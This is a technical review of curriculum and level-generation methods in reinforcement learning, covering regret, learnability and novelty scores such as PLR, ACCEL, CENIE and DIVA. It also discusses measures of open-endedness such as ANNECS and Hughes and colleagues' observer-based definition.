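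The main test used mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random layouts the agent can walk to the goal without the key, so the few layouts that require it are easy to miss. PLR did extremely badly with PVL or MaxMC but was the best of the older methods with MNA. DEGen with MNA did better, and its lead grew when the training mazes expanded from 13 by 13 cells to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21.

Sampling for learnability also did poorly on the key mazes. Mead and colleagues suggest that the success rate may provide too little information here because it records only the final result. An agent that has picked up the key but not yet opened the door scores the same as one that has done nothing. Training with DEGen, however, took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL, and the comparison gave each method the same number of agent updates, not the same computing time.

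*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) adds a different signal to PVL. It trains a model to predict what the agent will observe next and includes the model's average error in the regret estimate, on the reasoning that regret depends partly on how well the agent's predictions match the way the level works.

TRACED's agents succeeded in 70% of attempts on 12 unfamiliar mazes when the two parts had equal weight and a further term accounted for effects on other levels. Without prediction error, they succeeded in 60%, but with only five training runs, the difference could be due to chance. With 100 times the weight on prediction error, they succeeded in 7%. Unpredictability can therefore at best supplement a measure of performance. In a maze with randomly flickering tiles, prediction error would stay high no matter how much the agent trained.

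### A guarantee that training converges

The minimax regret guarantee applies only if the game reaches equilibrium, and earlier UED methods could not ensure that it would. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, changed the game to make convergence provable. Their teacher does not build levels. It assigns a probability yᵢ to each level i in a fixed collection and tries to maximize:

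Σ yᵢ sᵢ − α Σ yᵢ log yᵢ

Here sᵢ is the agent's regret on level i. The second term, with α > 0, is an entropy bonus that is largest when the probabilities are equal, which keeps the teacher from putting all the probability on one level. The bonus also ensures that the teacher has exactly one best set of probabilities for any fixed policy. If the teacher learns much faster than the agent, the method provably finds a policy that small adjustments can barely improve, and does so in a limited number of steps.

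That is a weaker result than finding the best policy overall. It also requires a fixed collection of levels and a score that exactly opposes the agent's reward, as regret does. Learnability does not meet the second requirement, because an agent that improves from p = 0.1 to p = 0.5 raises both its own reward and the teacher's score.

Unlike the version in the proof, the practical version adds new levels during training and sometimes uses learnability as the score. Results are mixed on which score is better. In XLand-Minigrid, the method beat earlier ones only when it used learnability. In Minigrid, where a program can compute true regret, regret gave by far the best results on the agents' worst levels.

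Monette and colleagues also extended learnability to tasks with graded rewards. Variance alone did not work, because in several environments the returns varied most on levels where the agent did very badly. They therefore multiply the standard deviation of a level's returns by a bell curve centred on the average return over all stored levels, so a level scores well if its returns vary and their mean is close to that average. The formula still assumes a deterministic environment.

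### Designing the task together with the level

The methods above vary the level but keep the task the same. A general agent also needs varied tasks, but pairing tasks with levels at random often produces impossible combinations, such as an order to open a red door in a room without doors. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues built ATLAS to choose the task and level together. It represents each task as a small diagram of stages, for example "go to a ball, then go to a red square", and applies robust PLR or ACCEL to pairs of a task and a level.

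Only 2.7% of independently drawn pairs of tasks and levels were solvable. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost nothing, while ATLAS gradually filled its buffer with pairs that were nearly all solvable. A version of ACCEL that started with one room, one object and a one-stage task did about as well as the versions that started with complex random pairs.

They then restricted each task to objects present in its level, which raised the solvable share to 83.4%. After this change, random sampling matched ATLAS, at about 92% success on hand-designed tests. Regret-based selection had helped mainly by removing impossible pairs of task and level, which a simple rule in the generator could largely do. Rutherford and colleagues similarly found that all methods performed about equally on Minigrid mazes with at most half the usual number of walls. Before building a teacher, a developer should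 therefore measure how many random environments are solvable and how often the agent succeeds in them.

### Effects on other levels

A success rate on one level does not show whether practice there helps the agent on other levels. Cho and colleagues estimate that benefit with a score called *co-learnability*. After the agent trains on a level, they record how much its estimated regret falls on the levels it replays next, and they prioritize levels followed by large falls. The estimate is rough because the agent trains on several levels at a time, so a level can get credit for an improvement that another level caused.

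A more direct method is to test the agent before and after it trains in the new environment. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, the teacher's reward is the total change in the agent's performance over a fixed set of evaluation environments, minus a penalty if the gains are uneven. An impossible maze or a coin toss would normally earn no reward, since practicing on it doesn't improve the agent. Because each reward requires a full round of training and testing, the system also trains a model to generate artificial records of agents' progress. The reward also depends on what the evaluation set contains. If it has no labyrinths, the teacher gets no reward for teaching the agent to solve them.

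High scores do not ensure variety. If an agent solves a maze half the time, a thousand slightly altered copies may all score close to 0.25 and fill the buffer until the agent masters them. Some researchers therefore combine regret with a novelty bonus.

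## Measuring novelty by what the agent experiences

For training purposes, two levels differ if they lead the agent through different states and actions. A *state-action pair* is the agent's situation at one step and the action it took there, such as turning left at a junction. Moving the only gap in a maze's dividing wall therefore makes the level very different, while a change in a sealed-off corner has no effect on the measure.

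The result also depends on the policy. A novice agent that gets stuck at the first wall of every maze collects nearly the same pairs in all of them, so a developer has to repeat the measurement as the agent improves.

### Distances between trajectories

Li, Varakantham and Li (2023), in *Generalization through Diversity*, introduced *DIPLR*, which compares levels by the agent's *trajectories*, the records of its attempts. DIPLR runs the current agent on two levels, treats the state-action pairs from each as a set of points, and computes the *Wasserstein distance* between the sets. This is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match the other. Suppose an agent's positions along a corridor are 1, 2 and 3 on one level and 2, 3 and 7 on another. Moving the points by 1, 1 and 4 matches the sets with the least total movement, so the distance is the average of those moves,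 2.

The Wasserstein distance can be computed from the samples alone. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which works for tile patterns, is unsuitable here because it requires an estimate of how often each pair occurs and gives no useful value when two levels have no pairs in common.

DIPLR extends prioritized level replay (PLR). It scores a level's diversity by its distance to the nearest other level in the buffer, and chooses levels for replay by a weighted mix of this score and estimated regret. On eight hand-designed test mazes, it beat PLR by more than 20% on the interquartile mean, the average over the middle half of the results. It also did better than PLR in two-legged walking and car racing.

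A version that used only diversity did at least as well as PLR in the mazes and beat it on five of six walking terrains. Li and colleagues concluded that diversity helps more than regret. However, they estimated regret with positive value loss (PVL), which Rutherford and colleagues later found to rank many mastered levels alongside useful ones. The experiment therefore shows that diversity can beat a poor estimate of regret.

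DIPLR also requires a lot of computation. Because the policy keeps changing, each iteration discards the stored trajectories and runs the agent again on every level in the buffer. Teoh and colleagues add that Wasserstein distances are slow to compute and that DIPLR needs them for all pairs of levels. A buffer of 4,000 levels has about 8 million pairs, and doubling the buffer roughly quadruples that number. This growth is quadratic, although they describe it as exponential.

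They also object that DIPLR compares a level only with those now in the buffer. The agent may have practised similar situations many times on levels that have since been dropped, yet DIPLR would count the new level as different.

### A model of recent experience

Teoh and colleagues replaced the pairwise comparisons with a single model of what the agent has recently experienced. Their method, *CENIE*, works as follows.

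1. Store the state-action pairs from the last 32 levels the agent trained on, discarding the oldest first.
2. Fit a *Gaussian mixture* to the stored pairs. This is a probability density p(x) built from several bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, shape and weight. CENIE fits ten mixtures, with 6 to 15 clouds, and keeps the one that divides the pairs into the clearest groups.
3. Run the agent on a candidate level without training it, and compute the level's novelty from the n pairs x₁ to xₙ that result:

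   novelty = −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ)

4. Rank the levels by novelty and by estimated regret, and convert each ranking into probabilities, P_N and P_R. Replay each level with probability αP_N + (1 − α)P_R, where α is 0.5.

The novelty score is high when the agent's pairs lie where the mixture has little density. An attempt with three pairs at densities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 has a novelty of 0.77, and changing the third density to 0.001 raises it to 2.84. Averaging dilutes this effect in a long attempt. Adding one pair at 0.001 to 99 pairs at 0.5 raises the score only from 0.69 to 0.76. A level whose only new feature is a brief lava crossing may therefore rank as familiar.

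The fourth step can be illustrated with four invented levels, each weighted by one divided by its rank:

| Level | Novelty rank | Regret rank | Chance of replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 30% |
| B | 2 | 1 | 36% |
| C | 3 | 2 | 20% |
| D | 4 | 3 | 14% |

Level A has the lowest regret but still gets more than an equal share of the replays.

The window is deliberately short so that situations the agent has not met for a while become novel again and it can relearn what it has forgotten. However, a teacher could rotate through a few hundred familiar levels and keep getting high novelty scores.

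The developer also has to decide what counts as a state. For the walker, Teoh and colleagues used 24 sensor readings, including joint angles and contacts with the ground. For the racing car, they used features that a neural network extracts from the image. In the mazes, the agent sees only a five-by-five square of cells, and many places can look the same, so they used the internal memory of the agent's network. For the car and the mazes, novelty therefore depends partly on what the network has learned to distinguish.

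### Mazes, walking and racing

Teoh and colleagues added CENIE to PLR. They also added it to ACCEL, which mutates stored levels, except in car racing. They trained five agents with each method and used PVL to estimate regret.

CENIE improved ACCEL's results on all eight hand-designed mazes and PLR's on seven. On mazes of 51 by 51 cells, far larger than any in training, PLR's agents solved fewer than 10% without CENIE and nearly 50% with it. ACCEL's agents did about equally well with and without CENIE on these larger mazes.

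Results on such large mazes vary a lot between runs. In a separate experiment with ten runs and less training, Cho and colleagues reported a success rate of 20% ± 25% for ACCEL on mazes of the same size. The improvement in PLR is large enough to be encouraging, but five runs are too few to measure it precisely.

In the walking task, CENIE improved both methods on five of six test terrains and made no difference on the sixth. It also made training harder. ACCEL alone mostly replayed easy and moderate levels, even though its mutations could produce harder ones. With CENIE, ACCEL replayed more of the challenging levels as training went on. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the harder levels, which a better measure of learnability might also select.

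In car racing, the training tracks were curves defined by 12 control points, and the tests were 20 copies of Formula One circuits that such curves cannot reproduce. The average returns were:

| Method | Levels chosen by | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | chance | 214 ± 115 |
| PLR | regret | 392 ± 28 |
| CENIE, novelty only | novelty | 465 ± 42 |
| DIPLR | regret and diversity | 499 ± 20 |
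| PLR with CENIE | regret and novelty | 553 ± 32 |

Novelty alone beat regret alone in this test, and also on six of the eight mazes when the underlying method was PLR. On the walking task, novelty alone did no better than regret alone with PLR, and did worse with ACCEL. Teoh and colleagues suggest that novelty matters more in mazes because the agent gets no reward until it finds the goal, so it has to explore. They recommend combining novelty with regret.

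The two scores also overlap. In car racing, the buffer's total estimated regret was as high with CENIE as without it, or slightly higher, even though regret had only half the weight. This is probably because the agent's forecasts are less accurate in unfamiliar situations, which raises PVL. Such levels may be useful for training, but PVL can also be high merely because the forecasts are wrong.

Novelty could also relieve regret stagnation, in which a teacher keeps choosing levels where the agent can no longer improve. Pairs from those levels would soon fill the window, so the levels' novelty scores would fall even while their regret stayed high. This is plausible, but the experiments did not isolate the effect.

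### Coverage and generalization

*State-action coverage* is the share of possible state-action pairs that an agent has experienced. To estimate it for the walker, Teoh and colleagues collected pairs throughout training and projected them onto a plane using t-SNE, which puts similar points close together. They divided the plane into cells and calculated the share of cells each method reached.

| Method | Cells reached |
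|---|---|
| PLR | 43.4% |
| PLR with CENIE | 55.3% |
| ACCEL | 42.5% |
| ACCEL with CENIE | 47.6% |

CENIE widened the coverage of both methods and improved their test results. PLR with CENIE had the widest coverage, but the ACCEL agents did better on unfamiliar terrain, probably because ACCEL starts with easy levels and makes them harder in small steps. A developer therefore can't choose between training methods by coverage alone.

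The percentages are also hard to interpret. Each pair consists of 24 sensor readings and four motor commands, so the projection reduces 28 numbers to two. t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods much better than areas and large distances, so covering 55.3% of the cells does not mean covering 55.3% of the situations a walker could meet. Some empty cells may not correspond to any possible situation. Since CENIE selects levels for unfamiliar pairs, wider coverage mainly confirms that the selection works.

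### Searching for varied levels before training

CENIE can choose only among the levels its generator supplies. If nearly all of them are alike, running the agent on each one wastes most of the computation. *Enabling Adaptive Agent Training in Open-Ended Simulators by Targeting Diversity* (Costales and Nikolaidis, 2024) addresses this with *DIVA*, which searches for varied levels before training begins. It searches by measuring features of the levels, such as the sum of the changes of direction along a racetrack, without running the agent.

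1. Choose the features, and collect sample values from the kind of level the agent will eventually face.
2. Build a grid over the features that includes both the generator's random levels and the target values. Each cell can hold one level.
3. Mutate stored levels and measure the results. Keep a new level if its cell is empty or if it scores better than the level already there. Gradually move the search towards the target values.
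4. Rebuild the grid over the target values only, and continue filling it.
5. Train the agent on levels from the grid, drawn about as often as the samples suggest.

Costales and Nikolaidis tested DIVA on generators they had deliberately made repetitive. In one, the agent had to find a goal on a grid. The goal's row was the sum of 24 numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, scaled to the grid. The numbers can be set in about 280 billion ways, but more than 95% of these give a sum between −8 and 8, which puts the goal in roughly the middle third of the grid. Random sampling therefore produced very few distinct tasks from a huge number of distinct settings.

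DIVA's agents did better than those trained by PLR and ACCEL on this task, on a simulated chemistry game and on car racing, even though the other methods had three times as many steps of experience. In the chemistry game, PLR and ACCEL used about as many distinct settings as DIVA, but those settings produced much less variety in the stones the agent had to transform.

In racing, DIVA's agents also completed more of the Formula One tracks than agents trained directly on the target distribution. Costales and Nikolaidis suggest that this is because the search produced fewer but sharper bends, which are good practice for real circuits. The sharper bends were accidental, since nobody had chosen sharpness as a feature.

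DIVA had information about the target levels that PLR and ACCEL lacked, which gave it an advantage in the comparison. In the chemistry game, five samples were enough for DIVA to beat them. But a person still had to choose the features, and for racing this took trial and error. Two levels that match on those features can still give the agent different experiences. The agents also had several attempts at each level and could adapt between them, so the results do not directly measure success on a first attempt.

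Combining DIVA with PLR's regret scores did not significantly improve performance when the features were well chosen. With a poorer choice of features, the combination raised performance to about the level reached with the better choice. Regret may therefore be most useful when the developer does not know which differences matter.

### Novelty combined with success rates

DIPLR and CENIE both improved on PVL, a weak estimate of regret. Novelty may add less if a developer replaces PVL with p(1−p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. Searches found no 2025 or 2026 experiment that adds a novelty score to p(1−p). *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026), a benchmark on four-legged robots, includes p(1−p) selection, alone and combined with ACCEL, alongside regret-based methods.

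The closest experiment replaced regret with measured improvement. Li, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Marginal Benefit Driven RL Teacher for Unsupervised Environment Design*, rewarded a learned teacher for how much the agent's return on a level rose after training on it. The teacher tended to repeat itself, and its buffer was the least varied of those compared. Adding a rule that favoured levels with dissimilar states raised the buffer's diversity to about that of randomly generated levels, so the rule mostly corrected the teacher's own repetition. Both versions did well against other learned teachers, but the tests did not include PLR or ACCEL.

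Results from TRACED, a method by Cho and colleagues, are indirect evidence that a better regret estimate can replace a separate novelty score. On walking tasks, its agents matched or exceeded those of ACCEL with CENIE after half as many updates. But TRACED's regret estimate includes the error in predicting the next observation, which is itself a form of novelty, so the comparison does not separate the effect of estimating regret better from the effect of measuring novelty.

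There is still reason to expect novelty to help somewhat, because p(1−p) gives near-copies of a level the same high score. Monette and colleagues noticed that their learnability-based method kept some mazes with shorter routes late in training, and hypothesized that this might preserve a range of difficulty. Novelty would probably help most when the generator produces similar levels, as learned teachers and mutation can, and least when the levels are already varied.

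A direct test would take little extra work, because the attempts used to estimate p already contain the state-action pairs that CENIE needs. A developer could choose 1,000 levels from the same 5,000 candidates twice, once by p(1−p) and once by p(1−p) combined with novelty, then train an agent on each set and compare the two.

### Noise and wandering

Unfamiliar experiences are not always useful. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that CENIE is vulnerable to the *noisy TV problem*, in which a novelty-seeking learner fixates on something random, such as a screen of static. A maze with flickering tiles would produce new observations at every step, but the flicker would not help the agent reach the goal.

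More experience may not correct this error, because CENIE's score also measures how widely the observations are spread. Suppose two levels are equally common in the window and differ only in how much ten of the numbers in an observation vary. Each of the ten independently follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 on the noisy level and 0.1 on the quiet one. Even if the mixture fits both levels perfectly, the noisy level's average novelty will be higher by 10 × ln 10, or about 23. The noisy level would keep the higher rank however long the agent trained on it.

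Wandering could cause a similar error, although this is an inference, not an experimental result. If a maze's goal is walled in, an agent may keep exploring until time runs out, trying unusual actions in unusual places. The score is averaged over steps, so an attempt does not score highly just for being long, but the unusual pairs of place and action would still raise the average.

Mixing in regret is only a partial defence, because CENIE adds the novelty and regret probabilities. If Level A in the earlier table were impossible, it would have no regret but would still get 30% of the replays because of its novelty. Multiplying novelty by p(1−p) would rule it out, since the agent's success rate p would be zero. A solvable maze with flickering tiles would still pass that filter as long as the agent solved it only some of the time. To exclude the flicker, the developer would have to compute novelty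 from only the parts of the observation that the agent can affect or needs for its decisions.

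## Tracking novelty over a long run

Distances between environments, estimates of regret and CENIE's model of recent experience all score levels at one point in a run. A generator can score well at that point and soon afterwards stop producing new levels, and two runs with equally varied archives may produce very different levels over the following month. Open-endedness is a property of the whole sequence of levels, so to measure it, a developer has to follow a run and check whether levels that are both new and learnable keep appearing.

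### Counts from artificial life

Researchers in artificial life, who simulate evolving populations of programs or creatures, worked on this problem long before anyone generated levels for reinforcement learning. Mark Bedau's measures of *evolutionary activity* divide a simulation into components, such as species or genes, and give more weight to components that last. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes three of these measures.

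- *Diversity* is the number of components present at a given time.
- *Mean cumulative activity* adds up each component's activity over its lifetime, leaves out the part that does not reflect adaptation, and averages the totals.
- *New activity* is the number of new components that pass a threshold of activity, divided by the diversity.

According to *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022), evolution counts as unbounded if new activity never stops and either diversity or mean cumulative activity grows without limit. Bedau tested several simulated worlds, including Tierra and Echo, and none showed unbounded evolution.

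In a buffer of training levels, a component could be a structure such as a locked door, and its activity could be the number of stored levels that contain it. A structure that the teacher drops after one level would add almost nothing to the running total of activity, while one that appears in many later levels would add a lot. This total can still mislead, because a component keeps adding to it just by surviving. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a study of evolution in a cellular automaton, therefore also uses a version in which a component gains activity only when its share of the population rises, and the gain is the square of the increase. If locked doors spread from 10% to 30% of the stored levels, they gain 0.2² = 0.04, and they gain nothing more while they stay at 30%.

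*The MODES Toolbox*, by Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, first discards lineages that die out within a set time, so that short-lived mutants do not count. It then measures the survivors' *change* (how many types were absent at the previous checkpoint), *novelty* (how many have never appeared before), *complexity* (of the most complex type) and *ecology* (how many types coexist, and how evenly). If a simulation alternated between the same two populations, its change score would stay above zero, but its novelty score would soon fall to zero.

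A rise in novelty can come from noise. *TerraLingua* (2026) studies language-model agents that share a simulated world and write texts that others can build on. In two conditions, the agents wrote a larger share of novel texts than in the standard condition, but the texts scored lower for complexity, at 0.63 and 0.60 against the standard condition's 0.68. The paper also traced how far texts built on earlier ones, and concluded that the extra novelty came from noisier writing.

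### POET and the ANNECS count

These counts don't measure whether an agent can learn from the new environments. Wang and colleagues made this a requirement in POET, which keeps a population of obstacle courses, each paired with its own simulated walker.

1. Every 150 iterations, POET mutates courses whose walkers are doing well. It discards new courses that are too hard or too easy for the existing walkers and adds the most novel of the rest. Once there are 40 active courses, each addition sends the oldest to an archive.
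2. In every iteration, each walker trains on its own course.
3. Every 25 iterations, POET tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes its place.

The transfers in the third step let a walker learn a skill on one course and use it on another, such as a high-stepping gait. The original POET accepted transfers too easily, and about 50% of walkers were replaced each time. The enhanced version requires a transferred walker to beat the current walker's best five recent scores, both before and after a little practice. Replacements fell to 22%, and POET reached courses of the same variety and difficulty with about 80% of the computation the original version used.

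To track a run, Wang and colleagues count the *accumulated number of novel environments created and solved* (ANNECS). A course counts if it meets two conditions:

- When POET creates it, it is neither too hard nor too easy, judged against every walker in the run so far, including archived ones.
- Some walker eventually solves it, which means reaching the finish with a score of at least 230.

The count treats a course as novel if the existing walkers have not mastered it, and does not use distance between courses. A flat course that existing walkers cross easily adds nothing to the count, and neither does a course with a wall that no walker ever climbs. Courses created near the end of a run may not have time to be solved, so the last stretch of the curve can be too low.

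The original and enhanced versions ran for 60,000 iterations, five times each. A run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. At first their ANNECS curves were similar. The original's curve levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while the enhanced version's rose almost linearly to the end, slightly more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to train on before they can produce offspring.

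They had expected the original to stall because its few hand-picked parameters allow only a limited number of obstacle types. The enhanced version's terrain networks can keep growing and could in theory generate any landscape at any resolution.

The encoding is the most likely cause of the difference, although the comparison does not isolate it because the two versions also differed in their novelty measure and transfer rule. Wang and colleagues had tested each of those other changes separately with the old encoding, and neither made the courses more varied or harder. They also took the plateau as validation of ANNECS because the count had behaved as they expected, but one curve cannot independently confirm both the measure and the explanation for the plateau.

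A separate test showed that the later courses were more than trivial variations. Wang and colleagues took a hard course from the early, middle and late stages of each of the five runs and trained new walkers directly on each course, with as much computation as POET had used. They also tried a hand-made curriculum that raised the terrain from flat to full height in steps of 2%. Both approaches could solve early courses but did far worse than POET on the middle and late ones.

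Wang and colleagues still expected the curve for Enhanced POET to flatten eventually, when there were no new obstacle courses left that a walker could physically cross.

### Why a curve may flatten

The ANNECS count depends on the agents as well as the generator. In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning*, Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) ran enhanced POET with walkers whose networks could gain nodes and connections. With the usual fixed network of two 40-unit layers, the ANNECS curve rose more slowly after about 13,000 iterations, while with the best version of the growing networks it kept rising steadily. Nasir and colleagues concluded that a fixed network eventually lacks the capacity for harder courses.

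Their results give only weak support for that explanation. They ran each method twice, because one run took 50,000 to 200,000 processor hours. The best version generally used fewer nodes than the fixed networks, so network size alone can't explain its advantage. It also evaluated the most walkers, and growing networks did poorly when transfers were random or absent. How walkers trained and moved between courses may have mattered more than the capacity of their networks.

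A flat ANNECS curve can mean that the generator has no new courses left, that the agents can't learn the courses it offers, or that the agents need more time to learn them. To tell these apart, a developer could restart a stalled run from a checkpoint with larger networks or more training per course. If the count starts rising again, the generator still had new courses to offer.

### Novelty and learnability for an observer

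*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness for any system that produces a sequence of artefacts, such as levels, scientific papers or the successive policies of a game-playing program. An observer watches the sequence and tries to predict later artefacts. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artefact T after seeing the first t artefacts, and let E be the average over random variation. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

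Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at any point, there is always an artefact further ahead that it would predict even worse. Learnability means that seeing more of the sequence always makes a given later artefact easier to predict.

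A developer could apply this to training by saving copies of the agent at intervals, testing each copy on all later levels, and using its failure rate as the error. In the invented example below, the generator has produced five batches of mazes.

| Agent saved after | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Batch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 40% | 55% | 70% | 80% |
| Batch 2 | | 40% | 60% | 72% |
| Batch 3 | | | 45% | 62% |
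| Batch 4 | | | | 45% |

Failure increases along each row, so later batches are harder for any given copy of the agent. It decreases down each column, so practice on earlier batches helps with later ones. If the generator had started repeating itself, failure would level off along the rows. If it had drifted into impossible mazes, failure would still increase along the rows but would stop decreasing down the columns.

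The newest agent fails on 40% to 45% of the next batch throughout the run. A plot of that figure alone would be almost flat, and a developer might conclude that nothing was happening. Most novelty scores have the same limitation because they compare each new level with everything seen so far, never with an earlier, frozen state. The full table requires more tests, 1,225 for 50 batches.

### Repetition, noise and growing mazes

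A generator that cycles through the same ten mazes fails the novelty condition. Once the observer recognizes the cycle, it predicts every later maze perfectly, so no later maze is harder to predict than another. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure with a similar property for networks of on-off switches. The measure is zero when the network settles into a single repeating pattern and grows with the number and persistence of different patterns.

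Pure noise fails too. Suppose the error is the number of bits the observer needs to specify a maze, which is close to Hughes and colleagues' second, compression-based version of the definition. An observer that knows the rule needs about 158 bits for each uniform random layout of the 13 by 13 grid. The hundredth layout is no harder to predict than the tenth, so there is no novelty. Hughes and colleagues compare this to a television showing static. If someone keeps switching to a new, arbitrary kind of static, the observer may meet novelty at each switch, but earlier channels do not help it predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

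Mazes that only grow larger are a less clear case, because the result depends on how error is measured. A corridor maze takes about 77 bits to specify on a 13 by 13 grid and more than three times as many on a 25 by 25 grid. If error is measured in bits, the sequence therefore stays novel for as long as the grid grows. But once the observer knows how the generator carves corridors, earlier mazes don't help it predict where the next corridors will run, so the sequence is no longer learnable. If error is an agent's failure rate, the same sequence can be both novel and learnable for a long time, since larger mazes are harder and practice on small ones helps. It stops being novel when the agent finds a method that works at any size.

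The definition also admits a sequence that few people would call inventive. Suppose a generator changes the slope of a hill by a small random amount each time, with variance σ², and places no limit on the slope. After t steps, the best forecast of the slope at a later step T is the current slope, and the average squared error of that forecast is (T − t)σ². This error grows with T and shrinks with t, so an endless random walk meets both conditions. Hughes and colleagues call POET learnable because each mutation is small and a course's ancestry is a good guide to its features, but the slope also changes in small steps and its history is also a good guide to its value.

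Wang and colleagues anticipated the objection that POET does little more than wander randomly through possible problems. They pointed to what the walkers had learned, such as crossing very rough ground and bracing for a landing after a long fall. That answer relies on the agents' skills, which an error measured on slopes does not measure. Hughes and colleagues leave the choice of error to the observer because they think it expresses what the observer finds interesting. For a training environment, regret is a better choice than the shape of the terrain. The drifting slope would then stop being novel once the agent could walk on every slope that can be crossed.

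### The observer and the length of the run

The same sequence can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, an engineering student finds them both new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new in them. In Go, a program's improving play would never surprise an oracle that already knew the best strategy. It would surprise an average player, but at some point the player would stop learning from it.

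For training, the obvious observer is the agent. A human might reach the opposite conclusion about the same run, as in the earlier example of recoloured planets.

Learnability also depends on memory. A person who reads ever more advanced Wikipedia articles will eventually forget the early ones, and an article on the chain rule is harder to follow for someone who has forgotten what a derivative is. A longer history then no longer helps the reader, so the learnability condition fails. An agent that loses old skills as it acquires new ones would cause the same problem.

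Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended only up to a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated three-dimensional world. Its new capabilities began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to limits in both the task space and the agent's network. They expect POET to level off too, once its agents can solve every possible terrain.

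No finite run can settle whether a system is open-ended without limit. Suppose the hardest of 1,000 mazes is number 990. The novelty condition requires a harder one later, and maze 1,001 might have been harder, so the run neither proves nor refutes the condition. Learnability is easier to refute, because one clear case in which more experience made later mazes harder is enough, but proving it would also take an endless run.

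Both conditions also concern averages, so a developer needs repeated runs to separate a trend from chance. The five enhanced POET runs took about 1.1 million core-hours. Hughes and colleagues suggest a more practical version of learnability, in which the error can occasionally rise as long as the probability of a rise stays below a chosen limit.

A short run can also capture only an unusual early phase. *Seeking Open-Ended Evolution in Swarm Chemistry II* (2018) simulated evolving particles for 300,000 steps, ten times as long as earlier work. The rate of exploration dropped slightly after the first 30,000 to 50,000 steps, although new types of particle kept appearing. The paper concluded that the earlier studies may have observed only the start-up phase. A run of 60,000 POET iterations could also cover only a start-up phase.

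### Attempts to compute the definition

Hughes and colleagues suggest asking people or language models to judge novelty and learnability, or training a model to predict the artefacts. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) applies the definition with the trained agent as the observer. The system teaches an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in games such as *Overcooked*, where players prepare and deliver dishes together. The artefacts are computer-generated partners, and the error is the agent's regret with each one.

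They argue that novelty holds by design because the system builds each new partner to maximize regret. But the system maximizes regret for the current agent, while the definition requires later partners to keep getting harder for an agent frozen at any earlier point. The paper reports no test of old agents against later partners, but it does report that in most games the highest regret the system could find for the current agent fell over time.

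The evidence for learnability is better. The agent's scores with partners not seen in training rose over the run, and for a fixed partner a higher score means lower regret. But these test partners were different from the ones the system later generated, so this evidence is also indirect.

*Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) measures learnability for single outputs of an image generator. A second model, the appraiser, trains briefly on an output, and the score is how much the appraiser's error falls. If the appraiser already predicts an image well, its error has little room to fall. The score rewards each output for being quick to learn, whereas the definition of Hughes and colleagues requires earlier outputs to help with later ones. Every image in a series of unrelated images could therefore score well.

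### Endless mazes and general capability

In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) object that novelty and capability are in general unrelated. They describe a process that trains an agent on an endless range of mazes while steadily enlarging its memory. The process may score highly for novelty, but the agent can still only solve mazes. ANNECS has the same weakness, because its count rises whenever the agent struggles with a new kind of maze before solving it.

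One response is to require that new tasks also be interesting. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) adds a third condition to ANNECS, in which a language model compares each task with those already solved. Another is to measure novelty with a large pretrained model, which may recognize that a thousand mazes are all mazes. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares pictures from a simulation using CLIP, a model that turns images into embeddings:

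score at time T = 1 − (highest similarity to any earlier picture)

The paper's method raised this score by 0.009 ± 0.004 over the earlier method, a detectable but tiny increase. The score would probably stay low for endless mazes drawn in the same style. But it doesn't involve an agent, so it can't show that any agent has become more capable.

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that an agent can keep producing new and learnable behaviour without becoming more capable. They propose measuring the *bit-equivalent* of a level of reward, which is the least information about the environment that an agent needs, on average, to choose actions that earn that reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep raising the bit-equivalent of its reward at a steady rate, so that further improvement always requires new knowledge.

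They work this out for bandit problems, where each step consists of choosing one action and receiving a reward. With 1,000 possible actions, the bit-equivalent can never exceed about 10 bits, because that is enough to identify the best action. Even with infinitely many actions, the average bit-equivalent grows at most with the logarithm of time if the actions' rewards are independent.

Their example of an open-ended problem has an endless row of switches with hidden values. The agent may turn on any finite number of them and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. The values average −1, but about 16% are positive, so the agent can always earn more by finding more switches with positive values. The problem remains open-ended even when the sum only sets the probability of a pass-or-fail reward, so rewards need not grow without limit.

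By analogy, an endless supply of mazes that one method solves would not be open-ended, because the information needed for a perfect score stops growing once the agent knows the method. Any agent of fixed size also has a limit, because it can store only a fixed amount of information. A single walker in the enhanced POET experiments has 2,804 adjustable numbers, which at 32 bits each can hold at most about 90,000 bits. POET avoids this limit by storing more and more specialist walkers, but none of them has all the skills. No one has yet computed bit-equivalents for a realistic training environment.

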